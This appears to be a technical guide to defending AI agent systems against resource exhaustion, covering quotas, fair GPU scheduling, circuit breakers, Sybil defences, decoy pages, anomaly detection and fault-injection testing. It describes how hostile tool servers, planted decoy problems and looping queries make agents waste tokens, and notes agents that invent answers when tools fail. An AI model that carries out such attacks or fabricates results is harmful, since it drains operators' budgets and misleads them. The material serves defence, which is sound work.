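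Suppose a bucket holds 100,000 permits, gains 2,000 a second, and each token uses one permit. When the bucket is full, 200 requests of 500 tokens can go through at once, and after that four a second. If a client with a full bucket instead sends ten such requests a second, the bucket loses 3,000 permits a second and is empty after about 33 seconds. After that, six out of every ten requests have to wait or fail.

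A request for 120,000 tokens can never go through, because the bucket never holds more than 100,000 permits. A host that waits for enough permits will wait forever, and so will every request queued behind that one. The host could instead refuse the request immediately and explain why, or it could let the balance go negative. In the second case, the request goes through when the bucket is full and leaves a balance of −20,000, so the client's next 500-token request has to wait a little over ten seconds. The host also needs to limit how far the balance can fall, or a single request for 10 million tokens would go through and lock the client out for 82 minutes.

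Without debt, the most a client can use in *t* seconds is

100,000 + 2,000 × *t*.

That allows 220,000 tokens in the first minute. A simpler limit of 120,000 tokens per calendar minute has the same long-run average, but a client can use 120,000 in the last second of one minute and another 120,000 in the first second of the next. The bucket would allow at most 104,000 in those two seconds.

The formula allows about 173 million tokens over a day, which would cost roughly $519, so a token bucket doesn't replace a budget. As with a budget, the host can reserve the most tokens a request could use and return those it didn't use. For an agent's task, reserving tokens for each model call is easier than reserving them for the whole task, although the task may then stall halfway through.

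### Ten agents on one quota

Giving each agent its own key is the simplest form of isolation, but it works only if the provider counts each key's usage separately. Providers often set one limit for a whole organisation or project, so ten keys may still draw on the same quota. Separate keys still let the operator see which agent used the tokens and cut off one agent without stopping the others. To divide a shared quota, the operator needs its own gateway in front of the provider.

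In the earlier example of ten agents that share a million tokens a minute, nine need 60,000 each. If an attack leads the tenth to take 900,000, the other nine are left with about 11,000 each, less than a fifth of what they need. The table compares this shared quota with three ways of dividing it.

| Rule | Attacked agent | Each of the other nine | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 900,000 | About 11,000 | 0 |
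| Cap of 100,000 each | 100,000 | 60,000 | 360,000 |
| Guaranteed 60,000 each, the rest open to all | 460,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Guaranteed 60,000 each, cap of 300,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |

All three rules protect the nine agents. They differ in how much capacity they leave idle and how much the attacked agent can waste.

If the company pays by the token, idle quota costs nothing directly, but legitimate jobs may take longer. Under the cap of 100,000 tokens a minute, a job of 900,000 tokens takes nine minutes instead of one. If the company rents capacity at a fixed price, say $180 an hour for a million tokens a minute, the cap of 100,000 leaves $65 worth of capacity idle every hour, and the cap of 300,000 leaves $29 worth idle.

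At $3 per million tokens, the attacked agent can spend $83 an hour if it may use all the spare capacity, but only $18 under the cap of 100,000 tokens a minute. An agent that reads text from strangers should probably have a fairly low cap, while one that handles only internal records can use more of the spare capacity.

The company also has to decide what happens to guaranteed tokens that an agent isn't using. At night, when the nine agents are inactive, 540,000 guaranteed tokens a minute go unused. The company could lend them to other agents, but it can't take back tokens they have already used in the current minute. An agent that becomes active halfway through the minute may have to wait for the next one, which would be too late for a fraud monitor that has two seconds to answer.

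### Deciding whose work waits

A shared pool can run out without an attacker. According to an internal email quoted in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger, 2026), the Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens in May 2026, and the pool was empty by mid-June. The Army then brought back limits. Weisberger puts the annual supply at 100 million tokens. That figure is hard to believe for an organisation the size of the Army, because about 400 jobs the size of agent B's twenty searches would use it up.

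The five-country guidance mentioned earlier, *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*, is meant to help organisations avoid this. A Taiwanese news report, *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南* (吳, 2026), describes its three priority tiers:

1. Cyber defence and incident response.
2. Core business work, such as compliance and policy analysis.
3. Everyday productivity tasks, such as writing emails, which an organisation can slow down when demand peaks.

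gHale adds that the agencies want operators of critical infrastructure to identify the essential functions that depend on AI. They also recommend alerts for unusual use, and saving tokens through caching and reusable templates.

The guidance covers both "denial-of-tokens" and "denial-of-wallet" attacks. 吳 describes a denial-of-wallet attack as sending complex or looping queries until the victim's quota or budget runs out and legitimate services stop working. Denial of tokens presumably means exhausting the quota, so the two terms probably overlap.

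Giving cyber defence top priority makes sense because an organisation may need far more of it during an attack than on an ordinary day. SecurityWeek warns that a company-wide malware outbreak could require thousands of automated investigations at once and use up a quarterly security budget in a weekend. But intruders can create work in this tier by setting off alerts, so if there were no limit on the capacity the tier could use, a flood of false alarms would stop all lower-priority work.

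Weights avoid this problem because the lowest tier always gets some tokens. Suppose a million tokens are available each minute and the three tiers have weights of 6, 3 and 1. When all three have more work than they can finish, they get 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 tokens. If cyber defence needs only 50,000, the other two divide the remaining 950,000 in the ratio 3 to 1. During a real break-in, though, an organisation might accept a complete stop to email drafting.

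As with task types, the host should assign the tier from fixed facts, such as which program made the call.

### Separate worker pools

Agents can also block each other inside the host, even if each has plenty of quota. In the Google example described earlier, a few stuck requests tied up nearly all of a service's worker threads. Giving each slow tool a separate pool of workers limits this kind of damage.

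The number of workers a tool keeps busy is the number of calls per second multiplied by the seconds each call takes. Suppose a host has 200 workers, and its agents call a document service four times a second. At two seconds per call, eight workers are busy. If the service hangs and every call waits until a 60-second deadline, the calls need 240 workers, more than the host has. If the host limits that service to a separate pool of 12 workers, the other 188 stay available for other calls.

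The drawback is that the pool of 12 still applies even when the document service is healthy. If demand is then unusually high, the host will make agents wait for documents while workers in other pools sit idle.

### Sharing a GPU fairly

A company that runs a model on its own GPUs has no provider to enforce quotas. Software called a scheduler decides whose request runs next. When Sheng and colleagues wrote their paper, most systems took requests in order of arrival, so one client could fill the queue and delay everyone else.

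The *Virtual Token Counter* scheduler totals the tokens the model has read and written for each client. Written tokens count for more because the GPU has to produce them one after another. Whenever there is room for another request, the scheduler picks the waiting client with the lowest total. It updates the totals as the model writes, so it doesn't need to know beforehand how long an answer will be.

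Without a further rule, a client could gain priority over the others by sending no requests for a while. If its total was 5,000 when it returned and everyone else's was 400,000, the scheduler would serve it alone until it had used another 395,000. The Virtual Token Counter prevents this by raising a returning client's total to the lowest total among the clients already waiting.

Sheng and colleagues prove that two clients who both have requests waiting can't drift far apart. Let *w* and *u* be the weights of a token read and a token written, *L* the longest permitted input and *K* the number of tokens that fit in the GPU's memory at once. The difference in weighted tokens between the two clients never exceeds

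2 × max(*w* × *L*, *u* × *K*).

With weights of 1 and 4 and a memory pool of 10,000 tokens, the size used in one of the paper's tests, the difference is at most 80,000 weighted tokens, however long the clients queue. The paper also proves that any scheduler of this type, meaning one that never holds back a request that fits in memory and never interrupts one that has started, can be forced into a difference at least half as large.

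A well-behaved client also gets a limit on its wait. If it has nothing waiting or running, its next request starts within

2 × (*n* − 1) × max(*w* × *L*, *u* × *K*) / *a*

seconds, where *n* is the number of active clients and *a* is the GPU's lowest speed in weighted tokens per second. With ten clients and a speed of 4,000, that comes to 180 seconds. An attacker can't lengthen the limit by sending more requests. Typical waits should be much shorter, but a fraud monitor can't rely on a three-minute guarantee, so it needs a GPU of its own or a reserved part of one.

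Sheng and colleagues tested the counter against serving requests in order of arrival, limiting requests per minute, and using the counter without the rule for returning clients. They report that each alternative failed on at least one pattern of requests.

*Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that token counts can be a poor measure of use, because many short requests and a few long ones can add up to the same number of tokens but differ greatly in waiting time and GPU use. Its scheduler keeps two scores for each client. One combines tokens with waiting time, and the other combines the GPU's speed with how fully it is in use. Most of these figures are known only after a request has run, so the scheduler has to predict them. It processed up to 1.3 times as much work as the Virtual Token Counter and cut the wait for the first token by up to 60%.

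These gains came from ordinary chat records and artificial workloads, and the scoring may work less well on hostile requests. The first score divides a request's weighted tokens by 1 + 0.1 × (waiting time + predicted running time). If times are in seconds, the model writes 100 tokens a second and nobody has to wait, a request that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 adds 2,500 to the client's score. One that reads 1,000 and writes 10,000 adds about 3,700, which is only about 50% more for ten times the output. The second score doesn't correct this, because its formula doesn't include the length of the request. An operator who expects deliberate abuse may be better off with the plain count.

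One agent may send many requests in parallel, so *Justitia* (2025) shares the GPU between whole agents. It works out the order in which the agents would finish if they shared the GPU equally, then prioritizes them in that order. Suppose two agents each need the whole GPU for ten minutes. If they share it equally, both finish after 20 minutes, but if one runs first, it finishes after 10 and the other still finishes after 20. The paper proves a constant limit on how much later any agent can finish than it would under equal sharing.

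This method has to estimate each agent's work when the work arrives, and an attack can make that estimate far too low. *DriftSched* (2026) adjusts its estimates as actual token use diverges from them, which should help. A per-task budget is still more dependable because it limits how wrong the estimate can be.

### Circuit breakers and back-pressure

A *circuit breaker* stops an agent from calling a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, the host might refuse all calls to that service for 30 seconds and then let one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the host allows calls again, and if it fails, the host waits another 30 seconds before the next trial.

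An ordinary circuit breaker would not have stopped the hostile tool server that Zhou and colleagues built, because the server's replies kept the task moving and ended in a correct answer. A breaker for agents should therefore also count calls or tokens per task. The Secure Controls Framework's *Resource Exhaustion & DoS Resilience*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, calls for quotas, workload controls and the automatic suspension of runaway agents. Its description gives no threshold, so each operator has to choose one.

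Circuit breakers can also help an attacker. If one hostile customer makes a search tool fail five times, a shared breaker cuts it off for every customer. Separate breakers for each customer prevent this, but the host then takes longer to notice when the tool itself has broken down.

*Back-pressure* means that an overloaded service makes its callers slow down instead of accepting more work than it can handle. The service keeps a short queue and, when the queue is full, responds to new requests with a time to try again. If it handles five requests a second and requests time out after ten seconds, the queue needs to hold no more than 50, because any later request would time out before its turn. Solana's validators ran out of memory because their queue of forwarded transactions had no size limit.

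When a service delays an agent's call, the host should hold the call and retry it when the service allows. If the host passes the "try again later" message to the model, the message adds to the context, and the model may retry immediately. Back-pressure works only if callers cooperate, so the service must still be able to discard requests from those that don't.

### When identities are free

Every limit on a customer or agent depends on the operator being able to tell one sender from another. Suppose ten customers share a GPU equally, and one of them opens 90 more accounts, which researchers call a *Sybil attack*. That customer now controls 91 of the 100 accounts, and the nine honest customers' combined share falls from 90% to 9%. The guaranteed maximum wait in the earlier example rises from 3 minutes to 33.

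The operator can limit the damage from fake accounts by making all unverified accounts draw on one bucket. If they share 200,000 tokens a minute, a thousand fake accounts can take no more in total than one could. But an honest newcomer sharing the bucket with them may get almost nothing, so the operator should offer newcomers a way out, such as proving who they are or putting up something that would be hard to provide a thousand times over.

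**Verified identity.** An agent's operator can publish a cryptographic key and sign every request with the matching secret key. Web Bot Auth, a scheme developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets websites check these signatures. A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not that the request is harmless. An operator can also create as many keys as it likes, so the rate limit should apply to a verified company or person, with all of its keys sharing one allowance.

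Honest senders lose their anonymity and have to set up and protect a key. This is a small burden for large companies, but a student with a home-made research agent may not qualify for any registry that the website trusts. If an attacker takes over a verified agent, victims may trust it more than they would trust an unverified one.

**Deposits.** The data firm could ask for a refundable $5 deposit on each account. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would have to tie up $5,000, while an honest customer with one account would lose 25 cents a year in interest at 5%. The customer also has to trust the firm to give the money back.

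It's hard to write a fair rule for when to keep a deposit. If the firm keeps the money of customers who never collect their reports, an attacker can download each report and delete it to get the deposit back, while an honest customer with a broken connection may lose $5. Deposits therefore do little unless the firm can recognise abuse. This was easier for Solana's NFT sale program, which could charge bots for plainly invalid attempts.

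**Payment per request.** The x402 protocol, which Coinbase introduced in 2025, is named after the web's rarely used status code 402, "Payment Required". When an agent sends a request, the server replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and then does the work.

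A flat price has the same weakness as a limit on requests. If agent B charges 5 cents per request, a request with twenty supplier names still costs the firm 76 cents in reading. At 4 cents per supplier, the same request brings in 80 cents, so the attacker pays more than the firm spends. But a request with forty suppliers brings in only $1.60 and costs the firm about $2.71, because B has to re-read so much. The firm has to raise the price for longer jobs or split them up.

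Honest senders would have to pay 80 cents each time for a service that was free, and some can't afford it. Agents would also need wallets, and a hostile service could lead an agent to buy one useless answer after another. The agent therefore needs a budget for purchases as well as for tokens.

### Paying with computing time

Recipients can also require senders to do some computation for each message. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this approach, later called *proof of work*, for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer would solve a moderately hard problem, and the recipient's could check the answer with very little work. If each solution takes ten seconds, one machine can send at most 8,640 messages a day, while a person who writes 20 messages uses only 200 seconds of computing time. Dwork and Naor also described problems with a secret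 shortcut, so that an authority could spare approved bulk senders the work.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued that requiring senders to solve a computational problem for each email would fail against spam. Spammers could use hijacked computers to solve the problems, and a problem hard enough to stop them would also stop a good deal of legitimate mail.

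Some websites have nevertheless revived the idea by using browser puzzles against AI crawlers. In Anubis, a free program that many open-source projects have installed since 2025, the browser tries one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Requiring four zeros in base 16 takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average. A phone that makes 100,000 attempts a second needs about 0.7 seconds, while a GPU that makes a billion attempts a second could solve about 15,000 puzzles a second.

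The puzzle therefore slows honest visitors with old phones more than it slows a well-equipped crawler. The crawler's burden is even smaller if solving one puzzle lets it fetch thousands of pages. These gates probably work mainly because many crawlers don't run the scripts on a page, so they never attempt the puzzle. For the same reason, the gates also block some archives and people who have turned scripts off.

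Proof of work is poorly suited to protecting an agent as expensive to run as agent B. At 5 cents an hour for one processor core, a sender would have to compute for about 15 hours to match the 76 cents that a request costs the data firm. An honest customer with an eight-core laptop would wait nearly two hours. Paying the firm 76 cents would be much quicker, and the firm would receive the money.

### Decoy pages

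Some sites also try to waste a crawler's effort. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, introduced AI Labyrinth in 2025. When it detects a crawler that ignores a site's crawling instructions, it can use links hidden from human visitors to lead the crawler into a series of machine-written pages. Nepenthes, a free program, generates an endless maze of such pages and delivers them slowly.

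Serving decoy pages uses up the site's resources as well as the crawler's. Sending 10 million decoy pages of 50 kilobytes each would cost the site $25 for 500 gigabytes of data at 5 cents per gigabyte. If a model had to write 1,000 new tokens for every page at $15 per million, the bill would be $150,000, so a site should prepare its decoys in advance and reuse them. The crawler's operator may lose very little, since downloading and storing a page costs almost nothing. If a language model reads all 10 million pages, however, the operator would spend $30,000, assuming 1,000 tokens per page and $3 per million tokens.

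A maze that makes a language model read useless text is also a resource-exhaustion attack, whatever the site operator's reasons. It can catch a customer's shopping agent or an archive's crawler by mistake, and the owners of those agents and crawlers pay for the wasted work.

Decoys are more useful for identifying crawlers than for exhausting them. A site can put one hidden link on each page and add its address to robots.txt, the file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Crawlers that obey the file will skip the link, and the site can refuse further requests from anything that follows it. Refusing requests uses fewer resources on both sides than a maze does. The site should give people a way to get unblocked, because some browsers load links in advance and may follow the hidden one without a click.

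## Detecting overload, responding to it and testing the defences

A budget limits what each hostile task can cost, but the attack continues until somebody notices it and removes its source. If one hostile web page pushes 2,000 tasks a day to their limit of 75 cents each, the operator can lose $1,500 a day even though every limit works as designed.

### What to record

The host should record:

- the cost of each task, next to the usual cost for that type of task
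- the number of calls since it last verified any progress
- the tokens read and written on each call, with hidden reasoning counted separately
- errors, empty replies and retries
- how long the oldest item in each queue has been waiting
- an identifier that ties every call to the agent that made it and the task that caused it

The identifier is especially useful when agents delegate. Each of the 85 runs in the earlier example costs about 76 cents, which is normal for a supplier check. Nothing looks wrong until the host adds up the cost of all the runs that came from one request and gets $64. Every helper, scheduled job and background script should therefore carry the identifier of the original task.

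The baseline for a task's normal resource use should come from a fixed period that a person has checked. If the host instead recalculates it every week from the latest data, an attacker who raises resource use by 5% a week is never more than 5% above the baseline, but after six months each task uses about 3.6 times as much.

Errors are easy to miss because programs often handle them silently. In one of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, a planning program that couldn't read the model's reply discarded the error and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. In another, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responded to an empty reply by adding a corrective message to the history and calling the model again. Neither loop would appear in a crash log, so the host has to count the calls itself.

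The age of the oldest item in a queue is a better sign of overload than the number of items waiting, because fifty items might take a program ten seconds but a human reviewer nearly two hours.

### How loops, inflated replies and floods differ

| Signal | Loop | Inflated tool reply | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Normal | Normal | Rises |
| Calls per task | Keep rising | Often normal | Normal |
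| Tokens read per call | Steady or slowly rising | Jump after one reply and stay high | Normal |
| Verified progress | Stops | Often continues | Continues, but later |
| Queue age | Rises if the loop ties up workers | Rises if calls become slow | Rises early |

Suppose an agent has an opening context of 2,000 tokens and its tool replies are usually 1,000 tokens long. If the fifth reply is 30,000 tokens, the sixth call contains 36,000 tokens instead of 7,000, and every later call includes the extra 29,000. The growth from one call to the next looks abnormal only once, so an alarm that checks this growth only at every tenth call would probably miss it.

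Only 19 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed had a growing history that could fill the context window, so an alarm on context growth alone would probably miss many of the others. A series of calls without verified progress is a better sign of a loop. In a flood, each task can look ordinary, so the operator has to look at totals for each sender and for the whole system.

Decoy reasoning problems don't fit any of these patterns. The only sign of them may be extra reasoning tokens within a single call, so the host should count reasoning tokens separately.

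Zhang and colleagues compared a growth alarm with a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens as defences against inflated replies. Both stopped all six kinds of attack in a replay. The growth alarm acted after 2.3 turns on average and let through about 5% of the attack's cost, while the ceiling acted after 4.7 turns and let through 26%. The original growth alarm's two false alarms both came from sessions that started with very little text, where ordinary growth is proportionally large. Setting a minimum for the starting size removed both, and the comparison used this revised version.

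Content checks are a poor substitute for these measurements. Zhou and colleagues found that prompt filters and checks on the agent's output seldom flagged their attack. Such checks are designed to detect harmful or off-topic text, but the final answer was correct and the wasteful steps looked like a required part of the task.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system handles 100,000 tasks a day and 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile tasks and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day it raises

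10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are true. If the operator blocks every flagged task, it loses about 1,000 honest tasks to stop nine or ten hostile ones. If staff spend ten minutes checking each alarm, they need 168 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. With a ceiling of 75 cents per task, the ten hostile tasks can waste at most $7.50 a day, so investigating every alarm would make no sense. Without a ceiling, a single missed task could cost thousands of dollars. An operator should therefore set budgets first and use detection to find the attacks worth pursuing.

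For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest task in 10,500. A small test can't show this accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' growth alarm had no false alarms in one set of 210 normal runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 1.4%, or 1,400 false alarms a day here. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,500, an operator would need about 31,500 normal runs with no false alarms.

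Counting alarms by sender is more practical. Suppose 1,000 customers send 100 tasks each a day, and all ten hostile tasks come from one of them. An honest customer triggers about one false alarm a day, while the hostile customer triggers nine or ten true ones. Investigating every customer with at least eight alarms in a day would catch the attacker on 99% of days and wrongly pick out an honest customer about once every four months.

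That estimate assumes false alarms are random. But they will cluster on customers who often send long jobs, so the rule will flag honest customers more often than estimated. An attacker can also spread the ten tasks over ten accounts. Alarms on individual tasks should therefore mostly trigger mild actions that are easy to undo, such as moving the task to a slower queue or asking for approval before it can spend more.

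### A detector from Google

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses agents' logs. Simple statistical detectors first pick out unusual sessions, and slower analysis then examines those sessions and their individual tool calls. The service looks for endless loops, oscillating retries, and excessive use of computing, tokens or bandwidth. It recognises suitable agents automatically but doesn't analyse them until the operator turns it on. It needs logs that contain the full prompts and responses, so the operator has to protect any customer data in them.

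In December 2026, Google added a detector for wasted tokens to the service, which is in private preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* that Google tested the detector on simulated reviews of legal documents. The detector raised the share of deliberately wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%, without adding false alarms on demanding but legitimate work.

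This is a substantial improvement, but it may not apply to attacks between agents, because the patterns Google describes mostly involve a user who asks for too much text or endless variations. A hostile tool or partner agent could behave differently. The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the service raised before the new detector.

The detector runs about two minutes behind the conversation, and the agent keeps responding in the meantime. The accounting agent described earlier spent about $50,000 in under an hour, or more than $800 a minute. It would have spent at least $1,600 before an alarm went off two minutes into the loop, so it would still have needed a hard limit.

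### Responding to an overload

The order of the response matters because each step makes the next one safer.

1. **Stop new spending.** The host refuses new paid calls for the affected tasks and pauses their retries, scheduled jobs and background scripts. This has to happen automatically. In the Google Cloud case described earlier, Tom's Hardware reports that the customer received a budget alert the next morning, after A$10,000 had already gone onto his credit card. He also found nine safety features that could have helped but were off by default.
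2. **Preserve completed work.** The host saves verified results, a list of actions already taken, and the logs. If agent B has finished 14 of 20 searches, it can do the other six by reading about 35,000 tokens, plus a short list of the earlier results, instead of starting again and reading 252,000. The host should not restore the raw conversation, which may contain the text that caused the problem.
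3. **Cut off the source.** The operator blocks the particular page, tool, sender or partner that caused the extra work. In the Google Cloud case, the attacker never held the API key. They had found a forgotten public web address, and Google's own software attached the key to each request. The operator therefore had to close that address, because blocking one sender would have left it open to others.
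4. **Move critical tasks to reserved capacity.** This capacity needs a separate quota, and preferably a separate provider. Moving tasks before cutting off the source could bring the attack with them.
5. **Find the cause.** The operator looks at what the agent read or received just before its use rose, and whether the same thing happened to other agents. A damaged record and a hostile one may require the same emergency response but different repairs.
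6. **Restore service gradually.** The operator might let through a tenth of the work at first and watch the same signals before allowing more.

Restoring service can cause a second overload. As with the review queue described earlier, a system can use only its spare capacity to clear the backlog, so one that is normally busy 80% of the time needs four hours to catch up after a one-hour stop. The host should discard expired work and release the rest in small batches.

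### When the limits are the target

An attacker can shut down an agent by using up its budget. If a company lets its agent spend up to $100 a day and $1 per task, a rival can exhaust the day's budget with 100 requests that each use the full $1. Lowering the limit per task doesn't stop the attack, because the rival can send more requests. Zhou and colleagues also found that their attack still worked on most models under tight limits, by using as much of the allowance as it could.

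A separate limit for each customer makes it harder for the rival to shut the agent down. If no account can use more than $5 a day, the rival needs 20 accounts to use up the $100 daily budget. The company can also make all unverified accounts share one allowance, say $60, and keep the other $40 for verified customers. When the budget runs low, the agent could switch to simple look-ups instead of stopping.

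An attacker can also try to get somebody else blocked. If the data firm blocks any company that sends 100 wasteful requests, an attacker could send 100 in a rival's name. Requiring signed requests prevents simple impersonation, but it doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the rival's signing key.

Identity checks also don't help when hostile text appears on a real company's website, because the page really does come from that company. Suppose a seller posts a long decoy problem in the public reviews of a competitor's product. The purchasing agent uses more computation whenever it reads the competitor's page, and a host that blocks sources requiring too much computation would exclude the competitor. The host could instead read only the price and delivery fields from that page. The agent could then still consider the competitor's product, although it may miss a useful detail in the reviews.

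Blocks should be narrow and expire unless somebody renews them. The operator should notify the blocked company using contact details already on file, since an impostor may have supplied the ones in the request. An attacker can return as soon as a temporary block ends, but each return gives the operator more evidence.

### Testing with ordinary faults

An operator can test most of these defences without writing a hostile prompt. One method is *fault injection*, in which a tester deliberately makes part of a system fail and watches how the rest behaves. The test should run on an isolated copy with stand-in tools, no real customer data and no permission to make real purchases. It also needs its own provider account with a small spending cap, because if the defences fail, a test on a shared account could use up the working agents' quota.

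| Fault | What the stand-in does | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized reply | The search service returns 200,000 tokens of ordinary text | Keep the excess out of the context |
| Slow tool | Every reply takes 60 seconds | Time out and free the worker |
| Repeated errors | The tool returns the same error every time | Stop after a set number of attempts |
| Stuck partner agent | The partner accepts a task and never finishes it | Stop waiting and save the completed parts |

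A second version of the stuck partner should keep replying "still working", to check for a time limit that restarts with every message and so would never end the exchange. A limit can also be in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues point out that a cap on turns within one agent does nothing if an outer program keeps sending the work back to that agent.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under realistic failures, distinguishes errors that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, from errors that it can't, such as an account suspension. An agent that gives up at the first error would pass the suspension test but fail the timeout test.

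Existing tools can add these faults without changes to the agent's main program. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a fault-injection tool that can delay a tool, a model reply or a message between agents, or make a tool appear to be missing. The fault-injection tool marks the fault in the record of the run, so a tester can follow what happened next. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) labels each injected reply so nobody mistakes it for a real one. The label should stay out of the text the model reads, or the model may behave differently during a test.

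The tester should run the same faults with and without the defences. If the undefended system spends only 20 cents, the fault was too mild to test a 75-cent spending limit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same random seeds for every method to make such comparisons fair. It sets the chance of a fault per step rather than per task, which makes long tasks look more fragile. With a 10% chance per step, a two-step task has a 19% chance of at least one fault, while a 20-step task has an 88% chance.

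A test should check the agent's results as well as its spending. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's normal run, repeats it with one of 12 kinds of tool fault, and lets the developer try a fix against the same fault. Of the five agents tested, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong tool result, without crashing. An agent that invents the missing answer when a tool is slow would save money but should still fail the test.

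A code scan can find some loops before any of these tests are run. Hou and colleagues' scanner found 68 loops. A general coding agent found 50 of them and used about 34 times as many tokens per project. The comparison favours the scanner because it leaves out any loops that the scanner missed.

### What counts as a pass

The operator should choose the pass criteria before the test, or it may be tempted to accept whatever happens. For the data firm's supplier checks, they might be:

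| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Maximum spend | No task costs more than 75 cents, including its helpers and retries |
| Time to halt | No paid call starts more than two minutes after the fault begins, unless the task has recovered |
| Effect on other agents | None of their calls fails, and 95% of their tasks take at most 10% longer than usual |
| Benign tasks lost | The defences stop fewer than 1% of honest tasks |

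These numbers are only examples. Two minutes would be too long for a trading agent that has to answer in ten seconds, and a hospital might not accept losing 1% of its honest tasks. The spending total should come from the provider's records as well as the host's, because a background script that bypasses the gateway won't appear in the host's ledger.

One test run in which the limits hold is weak evidence that they work. If a fault gets past the limits in 5% of runs, a tester still has a 36% chance of seeing 20 successful runs in a row. It takes 59 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. To show with similar confidence that the defences stop fewer than 1% of honest tasks, the tester needs to run about 300 honest tasks without any being stopped. These should include unusually long tasks, since short ones rarely come near a limit.

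The tester should also start many faulty tasks at once, say ten, because tasks that each stay within budget can still use up a shared quota together. If they do, the system would meet the spending requirement but fail the one on other agents. Lowering the task budget might hide the problem in a test with ten tasks, but the problem would return with twenty. The firm would need to fix how its gateway divides the quota and then rerun the test.
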